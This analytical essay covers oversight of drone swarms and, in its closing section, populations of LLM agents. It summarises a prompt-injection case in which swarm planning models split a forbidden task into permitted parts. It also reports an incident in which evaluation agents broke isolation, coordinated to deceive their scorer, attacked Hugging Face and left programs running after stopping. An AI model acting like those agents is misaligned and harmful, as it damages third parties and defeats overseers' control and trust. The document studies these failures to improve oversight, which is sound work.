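A swarm can break a limit even when every drone complies with its own limits. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a simulated reconnaissance mission with three drones and a ground vehicle. A language model plans each vehicle's tasks, while conventional software controls its movement. An adversary hides an instruction in information that the swarm retrieves, and the models divide a prohibited task into parts that are each permitted.

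A swarm can exceed a mission-wide limit even when every vehicle stays within its own. In one test, each of the four vehicles transmitted 300 bytes, below its limit of 500, but together they sent 1,200 bytes, above the mission's limit of 900.

Kekatos and colleagues check the rules at the level of the vehicle, the squad and the whole mission. The mission-level check combines reports from all the vehicles. Because the reports are numbered, it can detect a missing one, and a separate clock reveals when a vehicle has gone silent. If evidence is missing, the check returns "unknown" instead of "no violation".

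The main scenario contained three violations, and the checks on individual vehicles found none of them. A central check that ignored missing reports found all three when the links worked. In two further runs, one with a lost report and one with a jammed vehicle, the central check wrongly cleared the swarm of a total of three violations, which the full system marked as unknown.

The designer still has to decide how long a silence must last before it counts as missing evidence. With a limit of two seconds, the system wrongly flagged a silent vehicle about three times per mission, and with five seconds, about once every two missions. With ten seconds, it raised no false flags but took about nine seconds to detect jamming.

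Kekatos and colleagues describe their tests as controlled experiments, not as estimates of accuracy in the field. They assume that a hidden instruction misleads only the planning model and that each vehicle still reports its actions truthfully. The system detects only violations of written rules.

It reports violations to a supervisor and does not override the vehicles. A swarm without external control has no supervisor, so its designer would have to program a response to "unknown". For a weapon, the sensible response is to hold fire. The mission-level check would also have to run on board the swarm, and if the swarm split, neither group would have all the evidence.

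### When the operator's link returns

Research on neglect benevolence suggests that a commander may do better to wait before correcting a swarm after a period of jamming, though the commander will probably want to act as soon as the link returns. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, asked 21 people to steer 40 simulated wheeled robots towards hidden targets. Each robot received the operator's heading with its own random error, so the robots set off in different directions. They then averaged their headings with their neighbours' every two seconds until the headings matched.

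Each new heading command reintroduced the errors, and even repeating the same heading would do so. Suppose a command leaves the robots' headings spread over 40 degrees, and averaging halves the spread every two seconds. An operator who sends a heading every four seconds never gets the spread below 10 degrees, because every command brings it back to 40. After 12 seconds without a new command, the spread is below one degree.

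In one condition, Walker and colleagues delayed messages by ten seconds in each direction. Operators sent about 18 heading commands, compared with 28 without the delay, and the swarm's average algebraic connectivity rose from 0.084 to 0.111. Leaving the swarm alone for longer appears to have helped it stay together. But operators found an average of 16.7 targets, down from 19.9 without the delay, because they were steering with old information. When the display predicted the robots' positions, they found 18.9, which was not significantly different from the result without a delay.

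*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proves that waiting to send a command can improve performance in a class of linear systems, and gives an algorithm for calculating the best time to send it. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) reports that people can learn to approximate that time, especially when a display shows how closely the robots agree. After an interruption, however, the operator has neither recent experience of the swarm nor a current picture of its state.

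The drones can better judge when they are ready for a new command. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests using the time since the last command, the accuracy of the swarm's heading and how well the swarm is holding together to estimate how long it needs. When the link returns, the drones could first report these measurements, then store any new heading until they have settled. This matters most if two groups have just met and are still combining their task lists, since a new command might reach only some of the drones.

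Drones should obey an order to cancel an attack immediately, because each can do so without first agreeing with the others. The onboard limits should also apply to the operator's orders. In Phillips and colleagues' tests, the dangerous command came from the ground station, and the drones overrode it. But the drones' check blocks only collisions, so they could still follow a badly timed order that splits the swarm.

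## Legal review of swarms under Article 36

Before a state puts an armed swarm into service, it has to decide whether it may lawfully use the swarm at all, however good the onboard limits are. The lawyers reviewing it must assess the whole swarm, but their evidence may cover only single drones or a smaller group.

### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies whenever a member state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether any rule of international law that binds it would prohibit using the weapon "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer can therefore approve a weapon with conditions, for example allowing its use at sea but not in towns.

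Article 36 leaves the review procedure to each state. It sets no testing standard and does not require states to publish their conclusions, and no international body checks those conclusions.

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Russia, China, Britain and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not. In a debate on 2 September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine's delegate said that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures while some members have none. He called the review of new weapons an emerging standard of international law. A United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye's delegate took a narrower view two days later, saying that each state would conduct reviews only in line with its own obligations.

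The United States requires, under its own defence policy, a legal review of any weapon that its armed forces intend to acquire. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 also requires senior officials to approve most weapons that select and attack targets without further action by an operator, once before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approval in cases of urgent military need.

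The directive also requires tests of whether the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request instructions from an operator. A swarm that cannot reach its operators would therefore have to stop. If machine learning or something similar changes how the system operates, the system must be tested again.

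These rules are in some ways more specific than Article 36, which has no provision on testing. But they are policy that the department can rewrite, whereas a state that has joined the Protocol is bound by Article 36 unless it leaves the treaty.

### Direction and limitation

A reviewer has to consider several rules, including the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. For a swarm, the rules against indiscriminate attacks matter most. Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

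A weapon can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose a swarm reliably finds and destroys the fuel depot it was sent to attack, but any drones with warheads left then attack whatever nearby looks similar. The commander can direct the swarm at the depot but has not limited its effects. A swarm that never leaves a small area and carries only two warheads has limited effects, but if it cannot tell an army truck from a bus, nobody can direct it at the truck.

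Neither test requires a forecast of each drone's path. Singapore's delegate told the expert group that the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction", according to a United Nations transcript. He said lawyers assess a weapon's effects from its normal, intended or expected use. Canada suggested referring to effects that people can "reasonably" anticipate. The law is therefore mainly concerned with harm. A swarm's pattern or a drone's path matters legally if it changes who or what the drones hit.

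Many swarm failures break no law, such as when forty drones block one another above their launch site and fly home. A test report that counts only successful missions is therefore of limited use to a lawyer, who needs a separate count of attacks on the wrong target, outside the boundary or after cancellation.

An attack with an approved weapon can still be unlawful. The commander must weigh the expected civilian harm of each attack against its military advantage, and must cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Once a swarm is out of contact, the commander can no longer cancel or suspend its attack. Either the drones must be able to break off by themselves, or the commander must use them only where the situation is unlikely to change before they strike.

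### Drone, software or group?

A state could review each type of drone, the coordination software or the whole group.

The individual drone is easier to review than the software or the group because its range, warhead and sensors are fixed. But as Verbruggen notes, checking each drone does not establish how the group will behave. Reviewing the software alone leaves out the physical limits on harm, since the same program could run on unarmed drones with five minutes of battery or on armed drones with an hour. The group carries out the attack, but it has no fixed form. It may have twelve members at launch and nine an hour later, and jamming may split those nine into two groups.

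Article 36 covers methods of warfare as well as weapons. An army might already have approval for a drone that one pilot steers, and then install software that lets forty of these drones divide targets among themselves. The software gives the army a new method of attack, and there is a good case for reviewing that method even though the drones are the same.

A legal review is probably most useful when it covers a configuration, meaning a type of drone with a particular software version, a range of group sizes, a set of links and stated fallback behaviour. The review should also cover everything that crews load onto the weapon before a mission. An improper software load kept the Golden Horde bombs from flying to the targets they had selected, and a review of the coordination software alone would not have caught that error.

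This approach takes more work than approving a drone once. It also requires a record of what the reviewers approved, so that the commander can compare the swarm with it before launch.

### When a change calls for a new review

States at the expert group disagreed about how large a change to a weapon should trigger a new review. Earlier wording referred to changes with a "substantial" impact, which worried Mexico, Belgium and others. Britain preferred "material" because lawyers who review weapons know that standard better. It proposed a new review after any modification that materially affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. The chair adopted "material" in his draft of 3 September and told delegates that "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous, according to a United Nations transcript.

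"Material" is the better word, but it is hard to know in advance which changes to a swarm are material. Jung and colleagues' two repairs, for example, worked separately but not together. A developer could have judged each repair immaterial and been right until the second was installed. The sensible course is to test the group again after every change to the software that coordinates it, and send the results to the lawyers if any legally relevant behaviour has changed. The lawyers would then not need to do a full review for every new map or battery gauge.

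A partner's change is harder to deal with. Suppose two allies fly a joint swarm in which drones bid for targets. One ally updates its drones to bid more aggressively. The other ally's drones now win different targets, although nobody has touched their software. Under wording like Britain's, it is unclear whether the second ally has modified its weapon. Its drones' anticipated effects have changed, however, so it has good reason to review the combination. To do that it would need its partner's new software or at least a chance to test with it, which the partner may refuse. (Türkiye stated that it did not read the experts' report as requiring states to share source code or training data.)

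Allies could agree before joining their swarms not to update the bidding rules without notice. They could also give each country's drones separate targets, so that a change in one group affects the other as little as possible.

Losses in flight do not count as modifications, because the swarm's designers expect them. The original review therefore has to cover the sizes the swarm may shrink to, including the sizes of any separate groups it may form.

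### What evidence is enough?

Delegates also argued over how to test autonomous weapons. Mexico wanted tests in conditions that reflect the unpredictability of real combat, and Ukraine wanted simulations that reproduce the circumstances of use. Australia said that realistic simulations give people confidence in a system and inform their judgement. Britain replied that simulations may be unnecessary if developers can establish a weapon's performance another way.

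Britain's point is reasonable for a single drone, which a developer can fly many times. It is less convincing for a large swarm, because few developers could afford hundreds of flights at full size. Thirty flights without a failure would support only a claim that fewer than 10% of missions fail, so most of the evidence will have to come from simulation. Ukraine's demand is also hard to meet, since nobody knows the wind or the enemy's jamming in advance. A tester can reproduce a range of conditions, and the approval should apply only within that range.

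The draft also required a weapon to be predictable and reliable, but states disagreed about how predictable it had to be. Australia and Singapore supported adding a word such as "adequately". Britain pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are technical terms with no distinct legal meaning. No delegation in that part of the debate proposed a maximum failure rate. Any single figure would be hard to defend, because a 1% failure rate might be acceptable if failure means a drone crashes in the desert, but not if it means an attack on a hospital.

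A reviewer could still ask the developer for four things:

- a list of the failures that matter legally, written before the tests;
- the number of times each occurred, at each group size;
- results from searches that deliberately tried to cause them, with false signals and cut links;
- the greatest harm the swarm could do if all its coordination failed.

The last item is the most robust because it does not depend on predicting the group's behaviour. It is also the least informative for an armed swarm over a town, because the answer may be that every warhead hits a home.

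### Eight drones tested, forty requested

Suppose a developer has tested a swarm of eight drones, each with one warhead, in 300 independent missions. No drone attacked the wrong target or left the permitted area. This is a lot of evidence compared with what is publicly known about swarm flights. The army now asks for approval to use the same drones and software in swarms of 40.

Some findings from the smaller swarm apply directly to the larger one. The warheads have the same blast, and each drone has the same range, top speed, onboard timer and ability to recognise a vehicle when it has a clear view.

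Evidence about how eight drones interact does not carry over in the same way to a swarm of forty. Eight drones form 28 pairs that could get in each other's way, while forty form 780. If every drone sends ten messages a second to all the others, each receives 70 messages a second in the small swarm and 390 in the large one, so the radio channel may lose many more of them. If the drones use the simplest consensus rule and each listens to every other, the longest delay at which they can still reach agreement falls from about 0.2 seconds to 0.04, so a delay of 0.1 seconds would prevent forty drones from agreeing but not eight. Bjerknes and Winfield's reliability estimates for swarms of wheeled robots also fell steeply as the swarm grew.

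The size of a swarm would matter legally even if its drones did not interact. If each drone has a 1% chance per mission of attacking a civilian vehicle by mistake, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one such attack is about 8% with eight drones and 33% with forty. If instead all the drones make the same mistake at once, the chance stays at 1%, but the result could be forty mistaken strikes instead of eight. Three hundred test missions with eight drones and without such an attack would make an error rate as high as 1% per drone very unlikely, but they would not rule out a shared error that occurs only in conditions the tests did not include.

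The reviewer can do more than accept or refuse the request.

| Decision | What supports it | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Approve only swarms of eight | The 300 missions | The army does not get the larger swarm |
| Approve five separate groups of eight | The same missions, if the groups cannot affect one another | They may share radio channels, airspace or targets |
| Approve 40 drones, of which eight are armed | At most eight strikes, as in the tests | The strikes may fall in different places |
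| Approve 40 for an area without civilians | Range, timer and a check of the area | The approval is of no use in a town |
| Approve 40 for general use | Tests at 40 and at the sizes to which the swarm may shrink or split | Cost, and conditions that the tests missed |

Five separate groups seem the easiest solution, but the reviewer should check that they are separate. They would need different areas, launch times and radio channels, and no shared task list. Even then, if each group had a failure rate of just under 1%, at least one could fail in nearly 5% of missions that use all five.

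The developer might be able to prove that some behaviour does not depend on the swarm's size. For example, limiting how many neighbours each drone responds to keeps the delay the swarm can tolerate above a fixed minimum, whatever its size. Such a proof would address the concern about delay, but not those about congestion or target selection.

For the rest, the developer could simulate the larger swarm and then fly it often enough to check the simulator. Matching the flights with eight drones would not be enough, because a simulator that assumes a perfect radio network might match them while the channel has spare capacity, then fail to predict what happens when forty drones overload it.

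On the evidence submitted, the reviewer should not approve a swarm of forty drones for general use. Approval limited to areas without civilians is much easier to justify, because unforeseen group behaviour there would mostly harm the mission. The approval would have to state that condition, and the commander would have to confirm before each launch that the area still has no civilians in it.

### The case for prohibiting unpredictable weapons

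The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict all others, according to Anews. The ICRC contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

The best argument for its position starts from the commander's duty to weigh civilian harm before an attack. Commanders cannot carry out this duty without a sound basis for estimating the harm, however careful they are. If the swarm is out of contact, they also cannot correct a bad estimate after launch.

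One objection is that "unpredictable" is too broad a term. Nobody can predict where each shell from a battery of guns will land, but an army can still use the guns lawfully if it knows how widely the shells scatter and keeps them away from civilians. The path of each drone in a swarm over an empty salt flat is also unpredictable, so a ban on that kind of unpredictability would cover swarms that endanger nobody.

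The ICRC's delegate told the CCW expert group on autonomous weapons that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. The group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), similarly prohibits the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires.

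However, a ban defined in this way is close to existing law. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says the ban would put the existing rules on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. The ICRC's other proposals would be new. They would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and allow others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. To illustrate the risk of allowing other targets, the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily and that returns to civilian use before the strike. The restriction would be valuable for a swarm with no link to its operators, because nobody could tell the drones that the soldiers had got off.

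### The case for existing law and national reviews

Russia's delegate said he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He argued that existing law applies fully, that autonomous weapons could have large humanitarian advantages, and that each state should choose its own methods of control. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that the United States and Israel also opposed binding rules.

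If a swarm's effects cannot be limited as the law requires, its use is already unlawful, so another prohibition may add little. The hard question is whether a particular swarm's effects can be limited in that way. A national reviewer with the code, the test records and a list of intended missions can judge this better than diplomats writing a treaty for every kind of weapon.

But this assumes that the reviewer does the job well. Ukraine said that some parties to the Protocol have no effective procedure, and outsiders cannot easily check the others. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches". In the case of the forty drones, two states could both say they had followed Article 36 even if one refused approval and the other accepted the tests with eight drones as sufficient and sent the larger swarm over a town.

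Even with a treaty, states could disagree about how many drones to test, because the draft measures set no precise limit on the area an autonomous weapon covers or the length of its mission, as the ICRC's delegate pointed out. Britain suggested that states voluntarily exchange information about their review practices. This modest step could soon be useful for swarms, especially if states explained what evidence they require before approving a larger group.

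### The case for bounding the effects

A reviewer might also accept emergent behaviour as long as its effects are bounded. Statements by Singapore and the ICRC suggest this view, though not in those terms. If the law requires people to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, a commander may not need to know whether the drones will circle, spread out or bunch up. Israel's delegate said that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously.

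This argument is strong where everything inside the boundary is a lawful target. For example, if four armed drones can reach only a stretch of desert that contains a column of tanks and no civilians, their effects stay within limits the commander has accepted, whichever tanks they attack and whatever route they take.

Over a town, limiting the swarm's area and number of strikes is not enough to satisfy the law. Four drones that cannot leave one square kilometre could still hit four homes. The limits reduce the number of victims, but the law also requires that the weapons be directed at military objectives. The commander would also need reliable evidence about which targets the drones choose, including when their links fail.

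The bounds also have to be reliable. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt wanted the expert group to restore a reference to the number of engagements, which would limit how often a weapon may attack. For a swarm, someone has to decide whether that number applies to each drone or to the whole group. If it applies to the group, jamming can prevent the drones from keeping a shared count.

Reviewers' most practical starting point is still the limits of a swarm's effects. They can often establish how far the drones can fly and how many warheads they carry long before anyone can predict the swarm's pattern of behaviour. Where civilians are within reach, the ICRC's objection applies fully, and the developer must also provide evidence about how the group behaves.

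### The expert group's report

The expert group met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. It met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said it adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The dates differ because the delegates had "stopped the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past its deadline. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

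The chair presented the report to diplomats the following week and said that the text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law. Earlier drafts had used the reverse order, "human judgement and control". Israel preferred the new order because the old one might suggest continuous human control of the weapon. Türkiye likewise said that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct control at every phase. On this reading, a commander could exercise the required control before launch, and an armed swarm that later lost contact would not automatically break the rule.

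The final version contains no reference to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch. The July draft had required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable", according to the ICRC's working paper. On 3 September the draft still referred to predictability, although a United Nations transcript shows that Chile complained that explainability no longer had the same status. Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on weakening the text. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

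According to the chair, the report requires that a weapon's use and anticipated effects "in different circumstances can be understood". For a swarm, those circumstances could reasonably include different group sizes and lost links. A reviewer could cite this requirement to ask for tests with forty drones, but a developer could reply that the text no longer specifies how predictable the swarm must be.

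The July draft called for testing in realistic and variable conditions. The chair's summary of the final report mentions measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life but gives no standard for testing. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version also dropped references to design and development, the stages when a swarm's local rules are easiest to change.

Neither the chair's summary nor the ICRC's working paper mentions swarms. Some swarms would still come under the report, because its description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. The chair explained that a weapon falls within the description if people give it a class of targets, rather than a particular formation they have identified, and it chooses among them. A swarm that searches an area for any military truck would therefore be covered. It is less clear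 whether the description covers a swarm that people send against one identified convoy and that divides the trucks among its drones.

### Two more years of talks

The expert group's recommendations went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Its members agreed to work out an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. According to Anews, a group of governmental experts will develop the text and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

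Delegations spent much of the final night choosing a verb for their agreement. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* quotes the conference's president as saying that some objected to "negotiate". That article gives the agreed word as "develop", while AP gives it as "elaborate". Cyprus Mail reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but under the consensus rule a single member can block them.

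Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate one. The president said that states should use the two years to clarify which weapons existing law prohibits and which ones states can regulate instead. Until they agree, a state that wants to use forty drones based on tests with eight will send the request to its own lawyers.

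## What robot swarms teach about overseeing populations of AI agents

Companies also run groups of LLM agents, which are programs in which a large language model chooses actions, such as searching the web or running code, and carries them out with tools. A developer can start thousands of copies at once. Most of the evidence concerns single agents or small groups, so whoever oversees thousands is in much the same position as the lawyer who must decide on forty drones after tests with eight. Research on drones can help only where drone swarms and groups of agents fail for the same reasons.

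### How language models settle on a convention

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, and the researchers tried four models. At each step a program paired two agents at random, and each agent chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent's instructions included its last five games but not the fact that it belonged to a group.

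Groups of all four models came to agree on one letter. In further tests, groups of up to 200 agreed about as quickly. No letter earned more points than another, so over many runs groups should have chosen each about equally often, but they chose some much more often than others.

The researchers traced this preference in a version with only two letters, Q and M. With no earlier games in its memory, an agent running Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. After playing M and then Q, and failing to match both times, an agent chose M next in 85% of cases. After playing Q and then M, again without a match, it chose Q in only 45%. The two figures would be equal if the agent had no preference between the letters. Each extra choice of M then enters another agent's memory and makes that agent more likely to choose M too, and groups ended up favouring M.

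Ashery and colleagues conclude that a collective bias can emerge among agents that have none individually, but the agents lack individual bias only when their memories are empty. The 85% and the 45% describe how a single agent responds to a given history, so a tester could have found the bias without running a group, by trying the right two histories. It would be hard to know which two to try, because with ten letters, a memory of five games can hold ten billion different histories. It is much easier to run the group and see which letter wins.

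### How a minority overturns a convention

The researchers then took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added "committed" agents that always gave the other one. In a swarm that uses plain averaging, one drone that never changes its value can eventually bring all the others to that value. Most of the language-model groups, however, kept their letter until the committed agents reached a critical share, and then the whole group switched.

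That share was 2% for one model and letter (one agent in a group of 48) and 67% for another model (16 agents in 24). Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

*Indirect tipping* (2026) reports similar experiments with 100 to 10,000 agents. As the groups grew, the outcome varied less from run to run, and the critical share approached the value predicted by a mean-field model, which treats each agent as if it interacted with the average of the whole population. For this narrow question, larger populations are easier to predict.

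Ashery and colleagues paired agents at random, but agents at work may communicate mostly with a few others. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) describes a test of whether this matters, with the committed agents at the best-connected points of a network, at the worst-connected points or at random points. Each case is run 200 times, and the critical share is the smallest share of committed agents that flips the group in half the runs. For most of their models, Ashery and colleagues instead used the smallest share that flipped the group within 30 rounds, so the two studies' thresholds are not directly comparable.

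*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites assessments that language models behave inconsistently in social simulations, and calls such simulations unreliable so far. The experiments are good evidence that a minority can tip a population of agents, but poor evidence of how many compromised agents a particular system could withstand.

### Swarm tasks and shared resources

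*Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes SwarmBench, a test in which agents move on a grid. This is closer to what a drone does than choosing a letter. Each agent saw only the five-by-five block of squares around it, had a record of its last five rounds, and could broadcast a short anonymous message to nearby agents. The researchers tested 13 models on five tasks, with five runs of each. The agents had to surround a moving prey, switch their lights in unison, carry food to a nest, form a shape, and push a heavy block out of an exit.

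Only two of the 13 models scored above zero at pushing an irregular block. In other tasks, agents crowded around food, much as the CCAST drones had blocked one another near their launch site. Agents also formed clusters that failed to share what they had found with the rest. Sixteen agents pushed a simpler block better than eight did, but larger groups were worse at gathering food. The agents' messages influenced what individual agents did next, but their content was only weakly related to whether the group succeeded.

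These models date from early 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones, so the scores are out of date. The finding about congestion may be less dated, because congestion depends partly on how many agents need the same square.

More capable AI agents do not necessarily behave better as a group. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), each agent decided whether to use a shared resource. With four agents and room for two, larger models overloaded the resource 72.5% of the time and smaller models 53.8%. Agents deciding by coin toss would have overloaded it 31% of the time.

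The paper suggests that larger models may overload the resource because they behave more alike, but they must also have chosen it too often. If each agent had chosen it half the time, three or more would have chosen it together in at most two thirds of the rounds, however alike they were. The evidence on model size is also weak, because the study's 43 runs varied several things at once.

### The Hugging Face incident

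In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest account of their behaviour as a group is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models communicated through unauthorised channels, and attributes the incident mainly to one internal research model.

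Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had a task that was impossible because of a flaw in the test. On 8 July one of them posted a request for help where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July the total was over 70,000 messages and files.

Most of this traffic was about ways to deceive the software that would score the agents' work. Agents formed teams, assigned one another tasks and developed conventions for vetoing or pausing an action. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. One agent became a leading coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it.

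The attack grew out of this search because agents hoped Hugging Face had information about the scoring. On 11 July one agent reported a way to extract data from the company's servers, and another reproduced it. The share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. At least one refused to join for that reason, but such refusals were very rare.

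Much of the effort was based on the agents' mistaken assumption that the scorer would inspect the records of their work for signs of cheating. They had taken this assumption from the same published paper about the test, so their agreement added no independent evidence, just as the drones in an information cascade add none by copying.

Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

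METR's investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them far too long to read, so they relied on other AI agents to analyse them. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. METR found several errors in their analysis and could not rule out that some of it was deliberately misleading. The counts of messages are more reliable than the classifications of motive.

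### Interaction or many copies of one model?

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the internal research model. Seven hundred copies that reason alike might all decide on the same action without influencing one another, just as identical calculators give the same answer to the same sum. If so, the agents acted together on the message board, but the board didn't cause them to act alike.

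Personal inboxes, which agents began using partway through the incident, illustrate both possibilities. One agent set up an inbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first inbox, which looks like similar reasoning. A third agent later copied the practice. It inspected an existing inbox, wrote that it would adopt the convention, and made its own. Similarity also helped agents communicate, since they often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense to anyone else.

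The agents' similar reasoning explains the sudden rise in participation less well, because they had been alike for days but most joined the attack only after the breakthrough appeared on the board. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Interaction was therefore probably necessary for an attack on this scale, and the agents' similarity made it easier for them to agree. Training may also have contributed, since an OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in some settings.

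A better test would be modelled on the experiment with sighted and unsighted whirligig beetles. A developer could run the same agents with and without access to one another's messages, in a securely closed environment. Repeating the July case exactly would be difficult because OpenAI has deactivated the research model and restricted access to it.

If the main problem is that the agents are alike, mixing different models should help. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises work by Okawa on debates between models, in which differences among the agents suppressed the shift towards a shared bias. But about 5% of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so having a second model from the same developer did not prevent cooperation. If the main problem is interaction between agents, the developer has to control which agents can exchange messages and what they can send.

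### Tests of single agents and tests of the group

Checking each drone does not establish how the swarm will behave, and much the same is true of AI agents. Ashery and colleagues' agents individually passed the obvious test for bias but still formed biased groups. Testing agents individually can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 would find an unauthorised way to send messages. A developer who tests 100 agents one at a time has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 1,200 agents, there is a 70% chance that at least one will find the channel, and it can then tell the rest.

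Testing a population of agents in software is much cheaper than testing a drone swarm in the air. A company can run the full population many times and keep every message. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) proposes using such runs to deliberately produce an unwanted group behaviour and find out which conditions are sufficient for it. This is similar to how search tools look for weaknesses in swarm software.

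However, testers can keep people out of a drone's reach, whereas the July agents attacked a real company during a test. A group test of capable agents is safe only if the agents can't reach outside systems, and they may look for ways to do so.

Someone also has to act on what group tests reveal. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had been creating improvised message boards since at least May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs, or failed to act on them, before the attack.

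### When a few agents move many

The experiments with committed agents support the lesson that a few members can steer a group, although the number required depends on the model and the choice. The committed agents stubbornly repeated one value, whereas the July coordinator gave other agents assignments and reasons, and some of those agents recruited more. One agent that hesitated to sacrifice its own task went along after others argued that its result would "save hundreds".

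LeBlanc and colleagues' defence of discarding extreme values does not carry over easily to AI agents, because proposals in ordinary language have no highest or lowest, as headings and heights do. Agents that choose from a short fixed list could count votes instead, but an adversary who can start many agents could then outvote the honest ones, whereas a drone swarm can refuse new members after launch.

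Proof of identity helps only a little. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed who had written a message but not whether its advice was sound. A captured drone that still has its keys poses the same problem, because its messages would still carry valid signatures.

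Overseers of AI agents do have the clear advantage of written instructions. The July coordinators left a long trail of them, unlike the unrecognisable leaders in Couzin and colleagues' model, so METR could trace assignments from one agent to the next. A monitor that did the same during a run could flag any agent whose instructions were spreading widely. Stopping that agent might not be enough, because others could take over its role, as happened while the first coordinator's share of assignments fell from roughly 20% to 5%.

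### What happens after someone cuts the links

AI agents that lose contact can end up with different plans, just as the parts of a jammed swarm can. Suppose 200 agents are deleting old files for a company, and a supervisor posts an order to keep everything from 2019. If the company shuts down the message channel because of an unrelated fault before 80 of the agents have read the order, those 80 will keep deleting files from 2019.

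To fix this, the company can pause all 200 agents before it closes the channel, then restart them with the same instructions. This is easier than pausing drones in flight, which use battery while they hover and could fall on someone if they shut down.

Central stopping works only where one organisation controls all the machines. Agents from several companies may share a task, and the July agents also used computers outside OpenAI. Stopping an agent also does not necessarily stop the programs it started or delete the messages it left on the board. Some agents left behind small programs that sent information to the board after the agents had finished. Unlike an ant's trail, which fades, a stored message can last unchanged until someone deletes it. METR found that after 13 July a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the signing convention.

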